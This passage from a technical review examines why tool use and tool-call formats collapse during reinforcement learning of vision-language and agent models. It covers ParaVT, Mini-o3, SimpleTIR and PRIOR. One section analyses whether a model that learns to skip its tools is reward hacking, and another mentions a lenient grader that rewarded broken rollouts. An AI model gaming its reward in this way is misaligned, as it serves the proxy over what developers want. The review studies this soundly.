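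To check whether the text of the model's attempts became more varied, the experimenters calculated what fraction of the three- to six-token sequences in the reasoning before a crop were distinct. This fraction fell during plain training and during training with the bonus, but stayed higher with entropy regularization.

For the images, they sampled 50 rollouts per question from models at step 40 and compared the crops. The overlap between two crops is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so identical crops score 1 and separate ones score 0. The average was 0.554 after plain training, 0.557 with the bonus and 0.494 with entropy regularization. At these averages, two crops of equal size would share about 71 percent of their area under plain training and 66 percent with entropy regularization. The model trained with the bonus made about three times as many crops as the plainly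 trained one, but they mostly covered the same parts of the image.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the more varied crops were relevant to the question. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare each crop with the nouns in the question. The scores were almost the same in all three runs, at 0.184 to 0.187. These measurements confirm that entropy regularization changed the model's behaviour as intended. They don't show that the wider range of crops caused the higher accuracy, since the method also changed the model's reasoning and made it longer.

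#### Tools as scaffolding

Kim and colleagues interpret early tool use as scaffolding, meaning that zooming into parts of an image early in training helps the model learn to reason about the whole image. The model keeps that skill after it stops zooming. If this is right, skipping the tool at the end of training is harmless only if the model used it earlier.

The comparison between plain training and training without tools gives this view only weak support. The gap is 1.1 points, and the paper reports a single accuracy for each condition. With 5,250 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, although testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Differences between training runs add uncertainty. The plainly trained model still used the tool in about 2 percent of rollouts. If the tool turned a wrong answer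 into a right one in slightly more than half of those rollouts, that would explain the whole gap without any lasting effect of early practice.

Scoring errors matter at this scale too. A copy of Qwen2.5-VL was used to classify which option each answer supported, and human reviewers disagreed with its classification on 4.4 percent of 384 sampled answers. They disagreed on 2.3 percent for plain training, 6.25 percent for the bonus and 5.5 percent for entropy regularization. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but they could still easily shift a comparison by a point.

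The two runs with entropy regularization provide better evidence. The model that could use tools scored 62.9 percent, and the one that couldn't scored 57.8 percent. If the first model used its tool as rarely in the test as it did at the end of training, in 3 percent of rollouts, those calls can explain at most 3 points of the gap. Using the entropy term for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5 percent, which fits the idea that early exploration matters most. However, both scores in the comparison are the best that the runs reached on the test benchmark during training, and picking the best score tends to overstate performance. It's also possible that entropy regularization works badly with a ban on tools for other reasons, since Mini-o3 had learned to reason with them. Testing the finished models with the zoom disabled would show more directly how much skill they had kept.

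In the crop-and-zoom experiment described earlier, models trained without the tool did about as well in tests without it as models trained with it. Access to a tool during training therefore doesn't always improve a model's skill without it, which gives less reason to expect a scaffolding effect from ordinary training. The tasks and starting models were different from Mini-o3's, so this result doesn't rule out an effect there.

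Kim and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment in other settings. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, tool use started at about 40 percent and again fell close to zero under plain training. A second kind of bonus, modelled on the one in *Pixel Reasoner*, raised tool use to nearly 100 percent within 20 steps, but accuracy again improved little.

They also trained a different system on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, with tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions. Tool use followed the same pattern. Accuracy was 46.34 percent after plain training, 47.23 percent with a bonus and 48.78 percent with entropy regularization. These scores match 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of 451, the size of the dataset's usual test set, so the highest and lowest scores probably differ by only 11 questions. The replication is good evidence that tool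 use can collapse with other tools and images, but weak evidence about which kind of training is best.

On CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, the original Mini-o3 scored 77.6 percent. Plain training lowered the score to 76.7 percent and training with the bonus lowered it to 74.5 percent, while entropy regularization raised it to 78.8 percent. The model trained with the bonus called its tool all the time but lost the most accuracy, so high tool use is not a reliable sign that training has gone well.

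### Is skipping the tool reward hacking?

In the first version of the ParaVT paper, Yang and colleagues call skipping tools "the canonical reward-hacking shortcut" and cite *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That paper distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the developer wants, from a proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

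The formal definition concerns a pair of reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the first function, and J₂(π) the same under the second. The pair is hackable if the policies under consideration include two, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves one reward and worsens the other. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, even though it cleans fewer rooms.

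Whether the definition fits the skip-tool shortcut depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is accuracy on questions like those in training, a reward for correct answers measures it directly. The reward and the goal then rank all policies in the same order, and there is nothing to hack. (ParaVT also rewards format, which a model could in principle pursue at the expense of accuracy, but that would be a different problem from skipping the tool.)

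The developer may also want answers that rest on footage the model has inspected, perhaps so that a user can check them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer, or 1.5 if the model also inspected the relevant part of the video. A policy that always inspects it and is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.70 under the proxy and 1.05 under the true reward. A policy that never inspects it and is right 72 percent of the time earns 0.72 under both. Training on the proxy favors the second policy although the developer prefers the first, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

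If both policies are right 70 percent of the time, however, they earn the same proxy reward. This comparison then doesn't meet the definition, which requires one reward to rise while the other falls. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to this kind of tie, a near-zero difference in reward between calling the tool and skipping it. Their label fits better if calls often fail and skipping earns strictly more, as may happen early in training.

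Hackability is also a property of the two reward functions, so it doesn't establish that a particular trained model has hacked its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank policies identically or one of them is constant. It is therefore easy to show that a reward for correct answers could be hacked if the developer also wants anything else.

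*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that applies to a trained model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and the policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy did. If accuracy is the true reward and the cold-started model is the base, plain GRPO in ParaVT does not qualify, because the average score on the six video benchmarks rose by 0.2 points. Mini-o3's training on spatial questions doesn't qualify either, because accuracy on 3DSRBench rose by almost 5 points. But training removed almost all of the ParaVT model's tool calls, so if the developer also values inspected evidence highly enough, that run could count as reward hacking even if the proxy rewards calling and skipping equally.

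Skipping the tool can also reduce accuracy later, if the model meets questions unlike those it trained on. A model that learns to skip the tool on short clips may keep skipping it on a two-hour film, where the overview misses much more. The reward would then be a poor predictor of performance in use, even though it measured performance in training accurately. Skipping the tool on the film would be a serious mistake whether or not the developer calls it reward hacking, and tests on the training questions would not reveal it.

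## How tool-call formats break down under random sampling

A model can also try to call a tool and fail because the software can't read its request. This happens in format collapse, when the model loses the tag structure that software uses to find its reasoning, tool calls and answer. Yang and colleagues call the version they saw in ParaVT "Format Fragility". Their model followed its format under greedy decoding but often broke it under random sampling.

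### Forms of format collapse

Many models mark the structure of their output partly with control tokens. A control token is a single token reserved for a structural purpose, such as opening a tool call or ending the model's turn. A tool call can break in at least four ways:

| Error | What the model writes | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tag name | A sensible request between tags that belong to another syntax | The parser finds no tool call |
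| Unclosed tag | Reasoning or a request that opens but never closes | The parser can't tell where the block ends |
| Stray control token | A tool-call tag or end-of-turn marker in the middle of ordinary text | The reply ends early, or the parser looks for a call where there is none |
| Empty call | An opening tool-call tag followed at once by the end of the turn | The parser has nothing to run |

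A more tolerant parser could recover a request under the wrong tag name, since it still contains everything the tool needs, but no parser can recover an empty call. The parser in *Tool-R0* (2026) accepts strict JSON, Python-style notation and JSON wrapped in a code block, as long as the text is inside the expected tags. The same output can therefore count as broken in one experiment and valid in another, which makes parse rates from different systems hard to compare. Models may know several syntaxes because, as *ACLArena* (2026) points out, tool-call formats vary across training datasets.

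### Why greedy decoding can hide the problem

Greedy decoding produces a perfect format as long as the right token is the most likely one at every step, whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.99. Under random sampling, that difference in probability matters a great deal, because the chance of at least one error grows with every token sampled.

Suppose a rollout needs six structural tokens, one to open and one to close each of the reasoning, the tool call and the answer. If sampling picks each token correctly 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. With four tool calls, the rollout needs twelve structural tokens and the chance falls to 54 percent. The 95 percent is the probability after adjusting for temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, if there is only one alternative token, the correct token needs a probability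 of about 0.89 before the adjustment to reach 95 percent after it.

Errors can also begin between the tags. If each reasoning token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an error that keeps the model from ever writing the closing tag, 39 percent of 500-token reasoning blocks will stay open.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In an illustration of format collapse by Yang and colleagues, the model opens its request with a tag meant for program code, then writes a Python function call instead of JSON. One unlucky token made the wrong notation a likely continuation. A broken call may also leave the rollout without an answer, because the cold start teaches the model to stop after a call and wait for the result, and no result arrives if the parser finds no call.

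Sampling does not always do this much damage. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, varied the temperature of GPT-3.5 from 0.2 to 1.4 on 200 tasks. The rate at which it named a tool that didn't exist rose only from 1.04 to 1.93 percent. The choice of model mattered far more. Llama-3-70B named a non-existent tool 42 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. These figures cover only tool names, and GPT-3.5 made its calls through OpenAI's function-calling interface, so they don't show how often a model would break tags it had to write itself. But they suggest that a temperature of 0.7 is harmless when the model gives the right tokens a high probability.

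### Tag closure in ParaVT

Yang and colleagues say a well-formed greedy output gets a format reward of about 1. When they sampled the cold-started model at a temperature of 0.7, before any reinforcement learning, the mean format reward was only 0.13, even though they had chosen this copy of the model for its stable format. The original Qwen3-VL averaged 0.03 in the same format. So reinforcement learning did not create the problem, although plain GRPO seems to have made it worse.

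The experimenters also counted how many sampled rollouts contained complete blocks:

| | After the cold start | Step 9 of plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts examined | 166 | 56 |
| Complete reasoning block | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Complete and readable tool call | 47.4% | 18.2% |
| Complete answer block | 30.1% | 19.6% |

The samples are small. If the rollouts were independent, the 25-point fall in complete reasoning blocks would be about 3.5 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fall in complete answer blocks is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Both results are less certain than this calculation implies, because the 56 rollouts cover only seven prompts, with eight rollouts each, and rollouts of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

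Wrong tag names caused a minority of these failures. During reinforcement learning, the rival code tag appeared in only 3.6 to 3.9 percent of rollouts, while most rollouts at step 9 had no complete reasoning block. A parser that accepted both tag names would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

#### Figures that don't fit together

It is unclear what the tool-call percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all the rollouts examined, since 47.4 percent of 166 is 78.7 rollouts and 18.2 percent of 56 is 10.2. They may be shares of the rollouts that attempted a call, which would make them close to a parse rate. The step-9 figure could then be 2 out of 11, which would fit the paper's report that tool calls had fallen almost to zero by step 7. But the cold-start figure would be harder to explain, because fewer than 47.4 percent of all rollouts would contain a readable call, even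 though the paper reports an average of 2.50 calls per rollout at that stage. The paper also reports that only 14.4 percent of rollouts contained any tool tag during reinforcement learning.

The format reward doesn't match the closure rates either. Under the default scoring in the released code, a complete answer block earns 0.5, so the 30.1 percent of rollouts that had one would alone add 0.15 to the mean, more than the reported 0.13. Yang and colleagues added some of the credit for answer tags later, as part of their repairs, so they may have scored the earlier runs differently. The mean format reward also stayed near 0.13 throughout plain GRPO, while the share of complete reasoning blocks fell by almost half. The closure rates are the better guide to what happened to the tags, despite the small samples.

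Training accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, but at step 9 it could not have exceeded about 0.20 if the scoring program had required a complete answer block. The program probably accepted some answers without complete tags. If so, the model could break its format and still get most of the accuracy reward.

#### Tool use in the greedy tests

In the final tests, under greedy decoding, the fully trained ParaVT model, which includes the repairs, called the cropping tool on at least 99.6 percent of questions in every multiple-choice benchmark. It usually requested about three or four crops at once. During training, at a temperature of 0.7, the same recipe had averaged only 0.21 calls per rollout.

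Random sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The training figure is an average over the run, whereas the tests used one finished model. The tests also used different questions and returned the frames of each crop instead of a written summary. Running the same questions through the same model at both temperatures would separate the effect of sampling from these differences. Until someone does this, the low call rate in training is weak evidence about how often the model calls its tool under greedy decoding.

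#### Could the length limit explain unclosed tags?

A response that reached ParaVT's limit of 2,048 new tokens would have lost everything after that point, including any closing tags. Answer blocks come last and were the least often complete after the cold start. This could be because the limit cut off many responses, or because errors built up over the output.

In the final tests, the trained model generated an average of 267 tokens per question, about an eighth of the limit. If the cold-started model wrote at similar length, its typical responses would also have been well under the limit. A response could still reach the limit if a sampling error kept the model from closing its reasoning and it went on writing. Yang and colleagues' example of format collapse is an output of this kind, but it is schematic, so it can't show how common such responses were.

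If most unclosed blocks came from such runaway responses, a higher limit would have helped only the ones that eventually recovered. The simplest check would compare closure rates between responses that ended on their own and responses that hit the limit, but the paper does not report this.

### When control tokens take over

In ParaVT, the right format remained likely enough that greedy decoding still produced it. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe failure, in which the broken output becomes the model's usual output.

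They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which the model must call several functions over several turns. A task might ask the model to check the price of a flight, book it and retrieve the invoice. In some of the 300 training tasks, a needed function or piece of information was missing at first, and the model was then supposed to ask for it instead of making a call. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the functions left the simulated system in the right final state and the model's calls matched a reference path, and 0 otherwise. There was no separate reward for format.

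Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call has matching tags, valid contents and no stray control tokens.
- A healthy response is ordinary language, with no tool tags, that ends properly.
- A polluted output mixes the two, for instance by putting a fragment of a tool call in the middle of a sentence.
- A collapsed output contains almost nothing except control tokens, such as an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker.

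Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and ordinary responses clearly apart. Fragments of tool-call syntax then began to appear in its ordinary responses, and eventually collapsed outputs dominated. As this happened, certain control tokens became much more frequent. Reward dropped suddenly, and the model's distance from its reference copy jumped and stayed high.

On BFCL-V3, plain GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 3.5 percent to 0. The drop is small in absolute terms because the model could hardly do the tasks to begin with. Qwen3-1.7B fell further, from 12.5 to 1.5 percent.

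#### How training could amplify a control token

Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens control tokens out of proportion to the rest of the output. Their token counts show this effect but not its cause. One possible explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A successful rollout with six tool calls contains six opening tags and many end-of-turn markers, while the names and values inside the calls differ from task to task. Each success would then reinforce the same few control tokens many times, even where they did not cause the success.

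Rare successes would make this worse. A model that solves 3.5 percent of tasks, with the same chance on each, fails all eight rollouts of a prompt about 75 percent of the time. It learns nothing from those groups, and training reinforces a lone success especially strongly, so a few lucky rollouts could greatly influence the model's habits.

A model that has collapsed completely gets little help recovering, whatever started the collapse. An empty call can't complete a task, so every rollout in the group earns 0 and only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still affects training. Hao and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight in ParaVT.

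Faulty grading can let broken calls persist by rewarding rollouts that contain them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes repeated reward collapses on a set of agent tasks graded partly by another language model. The grader gave high scores to some rollouts in which tools repeatedly failed to run because the model wrote malformed calls and then failed to fix them. In one, a tool-call tag appeared outside any complete call. *Maco-RL* attributes the collapses to this lenient grading, and a second collapse followed even after the experimenters tightened the rules.

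A mismatch between sampling and training may also have affected Qwen3-1.7B. The model normally writes its reasoning before it acts, and Hao and colleagues turned this off by placing an empty reasoning block before each action during sampling. They removed the block when calculating the update, so the model produced its tokens in one context and learned from them in another. In runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, the training examples also lacked the empty block. Hao and colleagues blame this mismatch for the collapse of those runs, which suggests that a small inconsistency in the prompt template can break a format even if the reward is sound.

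### A test in a different syntax

A score of 0 could mean that training destroyed the model's ability to use tools, or only that the model could no longer write tool calls in the required format. To tell which, Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, both in the model's native syntax, which they had also used in training, and in ACEBench's own template for calls.

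| Average score on ACEBench | Native syntax | ACEBench syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After plain GRPO | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 24.1 | 0.0 |

After plain GRPO, the model failed every task in its native syntax but did almost as well in the ACEBench syntax as it had before training. The average covers four kinds of task. On the three that need only a single step, the trained model scored 32, 24 and 43 in the ACEBench syntax, compared with 38, 20 and 46 before training, so it could still pick a function and fill in its parameters. A second run, in which the model received hints while sampling, also scored 0 in the native syntax but 22.5 in the ACEBench syntax.

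Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The model kept most of its score in the syntax of its training examples but dropped to zero in the other syntax. A low score after a change of syntax therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the underlying skill either.

The evidence covers only simple tool use. On the fourth kind of task, which takes several turns, the model scored 0 in the ACEBench syntax both before and after training, so the test can't show whether the model kept any multi-step skill. Multi-step tasks were also the ones the training was meant to improve. The near-equal averages suggest that the model kept abilities it already had, but they aren't evidence that it learned new ones that the broken format hid.

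In the ACEBench format, the model still ended its turns at the right time, presumably with the same end-of-turn token it uses in its native syntax. The damage therefore seems to be in how the model behaves when prompted to use its native syntax, rather than in the end-of-turn token itself.

### Instability after tool results

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trace a similar breakdown to the text that tools return in *SimpleTIR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, without a cold start, to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing over several turns. Training was smooth when the model could write only one response, but when it could take several turns, performance collapsed and the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, repeatedly spiked.

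Xue and colleagues' explanation starts with tool output, which may look unlike the text the model saw in pretraining. GRPO implementations usually exclude this output from the update, but the model still has to continue from it. Its next tokens become less predictable, and the problem grows because those tokens become part of the context for the next turn. In one rollout the researchers examined, the model's tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, some had very low probabilities in the second and third, and the fourth turn was nonsense.

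Unlikely tokens can produce very large updates. For a sampled token c, when the clip is not active, the size of the gradient is proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, A is the advantage, and P gives the model's probabilities for all possible tokens. Take a position with two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The square root is about 0.014 if sampling picks the likely token and 1.4 if it picks the unlikely one, so the rare choice has about a hundred times the effect. A wrong tag name where the model is otherwise sure of the right one is exactly this kind of event.

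The ratio can make the problem worse. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 when the model sampled it, and an earlier update on the same batch raised this to 0.01. The ratio is then 10. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, GRPO takes the lower of −10 and the clipped value of −1.2, so clipping doesn't limit the penalty.

Xue and colleagues also point to the shared advantage, which penalises good early turns when a later turn fails. They argue that this pushes the model towards answering in a single turn, which would reduce tool use even when the early calls were helpful.

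#### Filtering out void turns

To stabilise training, Xue and colleagues look for void turns, which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A void turn might be half a program, repeated text or a response that ended too soon. Their method, SimpleTIR, does not train on any rollout that contains a void turn.

The filtered model scored 50.5 percent on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Ordinary multi-turn training peaked at 20.8 percent within 1,000 update steps, slightly below the 22.1 percent of a model trained without tools. On the easier MATH500, the filter raised the score from 73.1 to 88.4 percent. Stopping a rollout at its first void turn but keeping it in the update gave only 26.1 percent on AIME24, so the benefit came mainly from leaving such rollouts out of training.

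The filter's success is good evidence that rollouts with void turns were harming training, but weaker evidence that unlikely tokens were the root cause. When Xue and colleagues masked the least likely tokens instead, the score reached only 23.3 percent, and masking the tokens with the highest ratios gave 26.3 percent. They argue that the masking thresholds are hard to tune and that masking single tokens doesn't stop GRPO from penalizing good early turns. If so, penalizing the wrong turns may matter as much as the size of the updates.

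This account could apply to Hao and colleagues' models, which ran for up to 30 turns and read tool results along the way. It fits ParaVT less well, because the cold-started ParaVT model failed to close many of its reasoning blocks before any reinforcement learning updates, so exploding gradients can't have caused those failures. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, the format also breaks in the model's first turn, before any tool has returned a result.

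## How broken formats and pretrained habits feed the shortcut

Format collapse can push a model towards the shortcut of skipping its tools. If the software often can't read the model's tool calls, rollouts that attempt a call earn less reward, even when the tool is useful, so training favours answering directly. This follows from simple arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also make the broader claim that both problems in ParaVT grew out of habits the model had before their training began, which is harder to establish.

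### How unreadable calls make a useful tool unprofitable

Let q be the parse rate, or the chance that an attempted call runs. Let p_T be the model's accuracy after a call that runs, p_B its accuracy after a broken call, and p_S its accuracy when it skips the tool. Under a reward for correct answers, attempting a call beats skipping only if

$$q\,p_T + (1-q)\,p_B > p_S$$

If a working call is better than a broken one, this is the same as

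$$q > \frac{p_S - p_B}{p_T - p_B}$$

Suppose the tool raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent when it runs, and a broken call always leads to a wrong answer. Calling the tool beats answering directly only if the parse rate exceeds 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. If the model still answers correctly after 30 percent of its broken calls, a parse rate above 60 percent is enough. If broken calls always fail but the model's accuracy without the tool, p_S, rises to 70 percent, the parse rate must exceed 87.5 percent. A parse rate that is high enough early in training can therefore be too low later, even if it hasn't changed.

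The same thing can happen within a single group of eight rollouts. Suppose four rollouts attempt a call. Two of the calls run and lead to correct answers, and the other two are malformed and score 0. The other four rollouts skip the tool, and three of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The callers' advantages add up to −1.03 and the skippers' to +1.03. The update discourages calling even though every call that ran led to a correct answer. If the two malformed calls had also run and led to correct answers, the callers' total would have been +1.51.

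These numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a closely related condition. Let I be the share of rollouts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those rollouts, and D the accuracy of the rest. In an idealised version of training with a reward for correct answers, I changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

The direction depends only on which side is more accurate, as in the earlier formula for a group of rollouts. If *I* counts every rollout that attempts a call, then *C* is the left-hand side of the first inequality and *D* is *p_S*.

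#### Why training may not simply repair the calls

Training could teach the model to write its calls correctly instead of skipping the tool, and in Hu and colleagues' idealised equations it does. The equations treat every possible rollout as separate, so the probability of each correct rollout grows by the same factor and the probability of each wrong one falls towards zero. In the group above, a quarter of the rollouts are correct with a working call and three eighths are correct without a call. Under the equations, the share of rollouts that attempt a call would fall only from 50 to 40 percent, while the share with a working call would rise from 25 to 40 percent, so every remaining call would work.

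A real model can't adjust each rollout separately, because all rollouts come from the same network and often share the same opening text. Suppose all four rollouts that call the tool begin with a plan to look at part of the video, and two of them then use the wrong tag. The advantages total +1.55 for the correct tag, which appears only in the two successful rollouts, and −2.58 for the wrong tag. The plan appears in all four, so its total is −1.03. The model therefore learns to use the correct tag when it calls the tool, but also to plan fewer calls. If the broken calls instead open with the correct tag and never close it, the opening tag's total is also −1.03.

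Tool use can fall further in real training than the idealised equations predict. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning cut the share of test questions on which the model called a tool from 50.6 to 5.4 percent. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 43.5 percent with tools available and 63.5 percent without them. If it was about as accurate when it chose not to call a tool as when it had none, the equations predict that the share would fall only to about 28 percent. This estimate is rough because the test questions differed from the training questions, but the larger drop fits the idea that penalties for bad calls also suppress good ones.

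#### Applying the inequality to ParaVT

ParaVT's figure of 47.4 percent after the cold start is ambiguous, but it may mean that 47.4 percent of sampled tool calls were complete and readable. If so, and if each rollout made one call and a broken call always led to a wrong answer, rollouts that called the tool would have been correct only 47.4 percent of the time, even with a perfect tool. The model's overall training accuracy ranged from 45 to 74 percent, so calling the tool would usually have been the worse choice, however good the crops were.

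The true penalty was probably smaller. The cold-started model averaged 2.50 calls per rollout, so a rollout with a broken call could still succeed through a readable one, and the scoring program seems to have accepted some answers without complete tags. If 30 percent of rollouts with broken calls still ended in a correct answer, and 60 percent of those that skipped the tool did, then about 93 percent of those with working calls would have needed to be correct for using the tool to match skipping it. The experimenters could measure the effect directly by sorting sampled rollouts by whether they made a working call, made a broken call or skipped the tool, then comparing accuracy across the three groups on the same prompts.

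Once calls become rare, the problem can get worse on its own. Only rollouts with working calls reinforce the correct syntax after a decision to call, so the model gets less practice at writing calls that run. Su and colleagues describe a similar trap for models that crop the wrong part of an image. A model with broken formatting can fall into it even if it would have chosen the right crop.

### The Tool Prior Paradox

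A model's tool prior is the probability it gives to tool-call text, in any syntax, because of training it received before the cold start. Yang and colleagues argue that this prior both helps and hurts, and call the resulting tension the Tool Prior Paradox. Their argument has three premises:

- A strong tool prior makes the model try its tools during reinforcement learning, which gives training some tool use to reinforce.
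- The same prior includes rival ways of writing a tool call, which resurface under random sampling and break the format that the cold start taught.
- A model with a weak tool prior keeps its format stable but doesn't try its tools.

If all three are right, a developer can't solve the problem just by choosing a model with more or less training in tool use. Yang and colleagues support the argument by comparing two models and by testing the effect of changing the tag for tool calls.

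#### The comparison of two models

Yang and colleagues repeated their set-up with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that they describe as having a much weaker tool prior than Qwen3-VL-8B. Its format reward stayed near 0.85, compared with an average of 0.13 for Qwen3-VL under plain GRPO, and it made no tool calls in 520 steps of reinforcement learning.

The two models belong to different generations and differ in architecture, training data and instruction tuning. Any of these could affect how well a model keeps to a new format, and two models are too few to separate the effects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a later revision of the paper that the comparison does not isolate the strength of the prior. They also did not repeat their training with different random seeds, so some of the contrast could be due to chance.

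The two models' tool use also differs less than it first appears. Yang and colleagues report that 14.4 percent of Qwen3-VL's rollouts contained a tool call, compared with none of Qwen2.5-VL's. The 14.4 percent figure seems to come from the run with their repairs, since it appears beside those results and fits that run's average of 0.21 calls per rollout. Under plain GRPO, Qwen3-VL averaged 0.02 calls per rollout. A strong prior may have led the model to use tools more at the start, but it didn't keep the model using them.

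Qwen2.5-VL's format reward may be high because a model that never calls a tool has less format to get wrong. Under the default scoring in the released code, a direct answer with perfectly formatted reasoning and answer blocks would earn 0.8, assuming the credit for reasoning before a tool call requires a call. Qwen2.5-VL's 0.85 is close to this, so its score reflects little besides those two blocks.

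This explains why a model can score well without calling tools, but not the gap between the two models. A direct answer needs four structural tokens, and an answer with one tool call needs six. If each token is sampled correctly 95 percent of the time, skipping the call raises the share of well-formed rollouts only from 74 to 81 percent. Qwen3-VL had also nearly stopped calling its tool, yet its format reward stayed at 0.13, and only about a quarter of its rollouts had a complete reasoning block at step 9. Something other than the number of tool calls must have made its format so much worse.

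The cold start probably wasn't the whole cause either, although it may have taught an inconsistent format. About 70 percent of its examples had no tool use, and some of those required only an answer block. The copy of the model that Yang and colleagues chose had also been trained on only about 16,000 of the 97,000 examples, going by its 500 steps of 32 examples each. But if Qwen2.5-VL received the same cold start, it kept the format despite these weaknesses. The comparison therefore suggests that something in Qwen3-VL's earlier training mattered, though it doesn't show that this was the tool prior.

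#### Whether a weak prior prevents tool use

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's prior alone doesn't explain its lack of tool calls. They gave the same model two tools, one that zooms into an image and one that runs Python code, and built three cold-start sets of 2,000 example traces each. All three sets contained the same 500 traces without tools, but the number of calls per trace in the other 1,500 differed between sets. After the cold start, every model went through the same 32 GRPO updates, with a reward only for correct answers.

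| Calls in each tool-using example | Effect of tools on accuracy after the cold start | Questions with a call after the cold start | Questions with a call after reinforcement learning | Final accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| Four or more | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

All three models started with the same tool prior because they were copies of one model. One ended up calling a tool on three quarters of the test questions and another on about one in twenty, so the cold start had a large effect on tool use. The pattern also roughly fits the call-or-skip inequality, since tool use fell most where access to tools had lowered accuracy most.

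Su and colleagues found that the same model used visual operations in a fair share of its early rollouts, even without a cold start, so it was able to try tools. Its call rate right after the cold start in ParaVT would show whether it never learned to request crops or learned and then quickly stopped. The claim that a weak prior prevents exploration would fit only if it never learned.

The stronger cold start also suggests this, since it ended Qwen3-VL's tool calls without changing the tool prior.

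#### The tag-swap test

Yang and colleagues tested the claim about rival syntaxes more directly. Qwen3-VL's native tag for tool calls is a single token and appears in the model's default prompt template. The rival tag, from a syntax based on program code, takes several tokens. In their main experiment, the cold start taught the native tag. They then ran another cold start that taught the code tag instead and measured which tags appeared during reinforcement learning.

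The model trained on the native tag wrote the code tag in 3.6 to 3.9 percent of rollouts. The model trained on the code tag wrote that tag in only 1.8 percent of rollouts and the native tag in 5.4 percent, three times as often, even though it had not seen the native tag in the cold start. This is good evidence that using the native tag was a strong habit from earlier training. The format problems are therefore unlikely to have come only from choosing the wrong tag for the cold start.

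The evidence that the code tag was also an inherited habit is weaker. In the first run, 14.4 percent of rollouts contained a tool tag, and about a quarter of those contained the code tag. But the paper's example prompt tells the model not to use the code tag or Python syntax, so if training used that prompt, the model might have copied the tag from it. Repeating the test with a prompt that never mentions the code tag would distinguish between these explanations.

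The sample may also be small. If the results came from a single step of 56 rollouts, 5.4 percent would be three rollouts and 1.8 percent would be one. Yang and colleagues also measured the tags during reinforcement learning, when training was already changing how often the model called its tool. Measuring them right after each cold start would better show what the model inherited.

Even if the code tag is an inherited habit, it is too rare to explain ParaVT's poor formatting. If each rollout with a code tag lost a full point of format reward, the average would fall by only 0.04, a small part of the shortfall. The model also left many reasoning tags unclosed, which aren't part of any tool syntax. Rival syntaxes might make the model less certain at other points, but the tag-swap test didn't measure that.

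In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the test "confirms" that the format problem comes from instability among several pretrained ways of calling tools. In the later revision, they write that the result supports this interpretation, but that the test does not identify when the model learned these competing syntaxes. The change matters because Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before ParaVT's cold start, so its tool-calling habits could have come from that stage instead of pretraining.

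### What reinforcement learning does to pretrained formats

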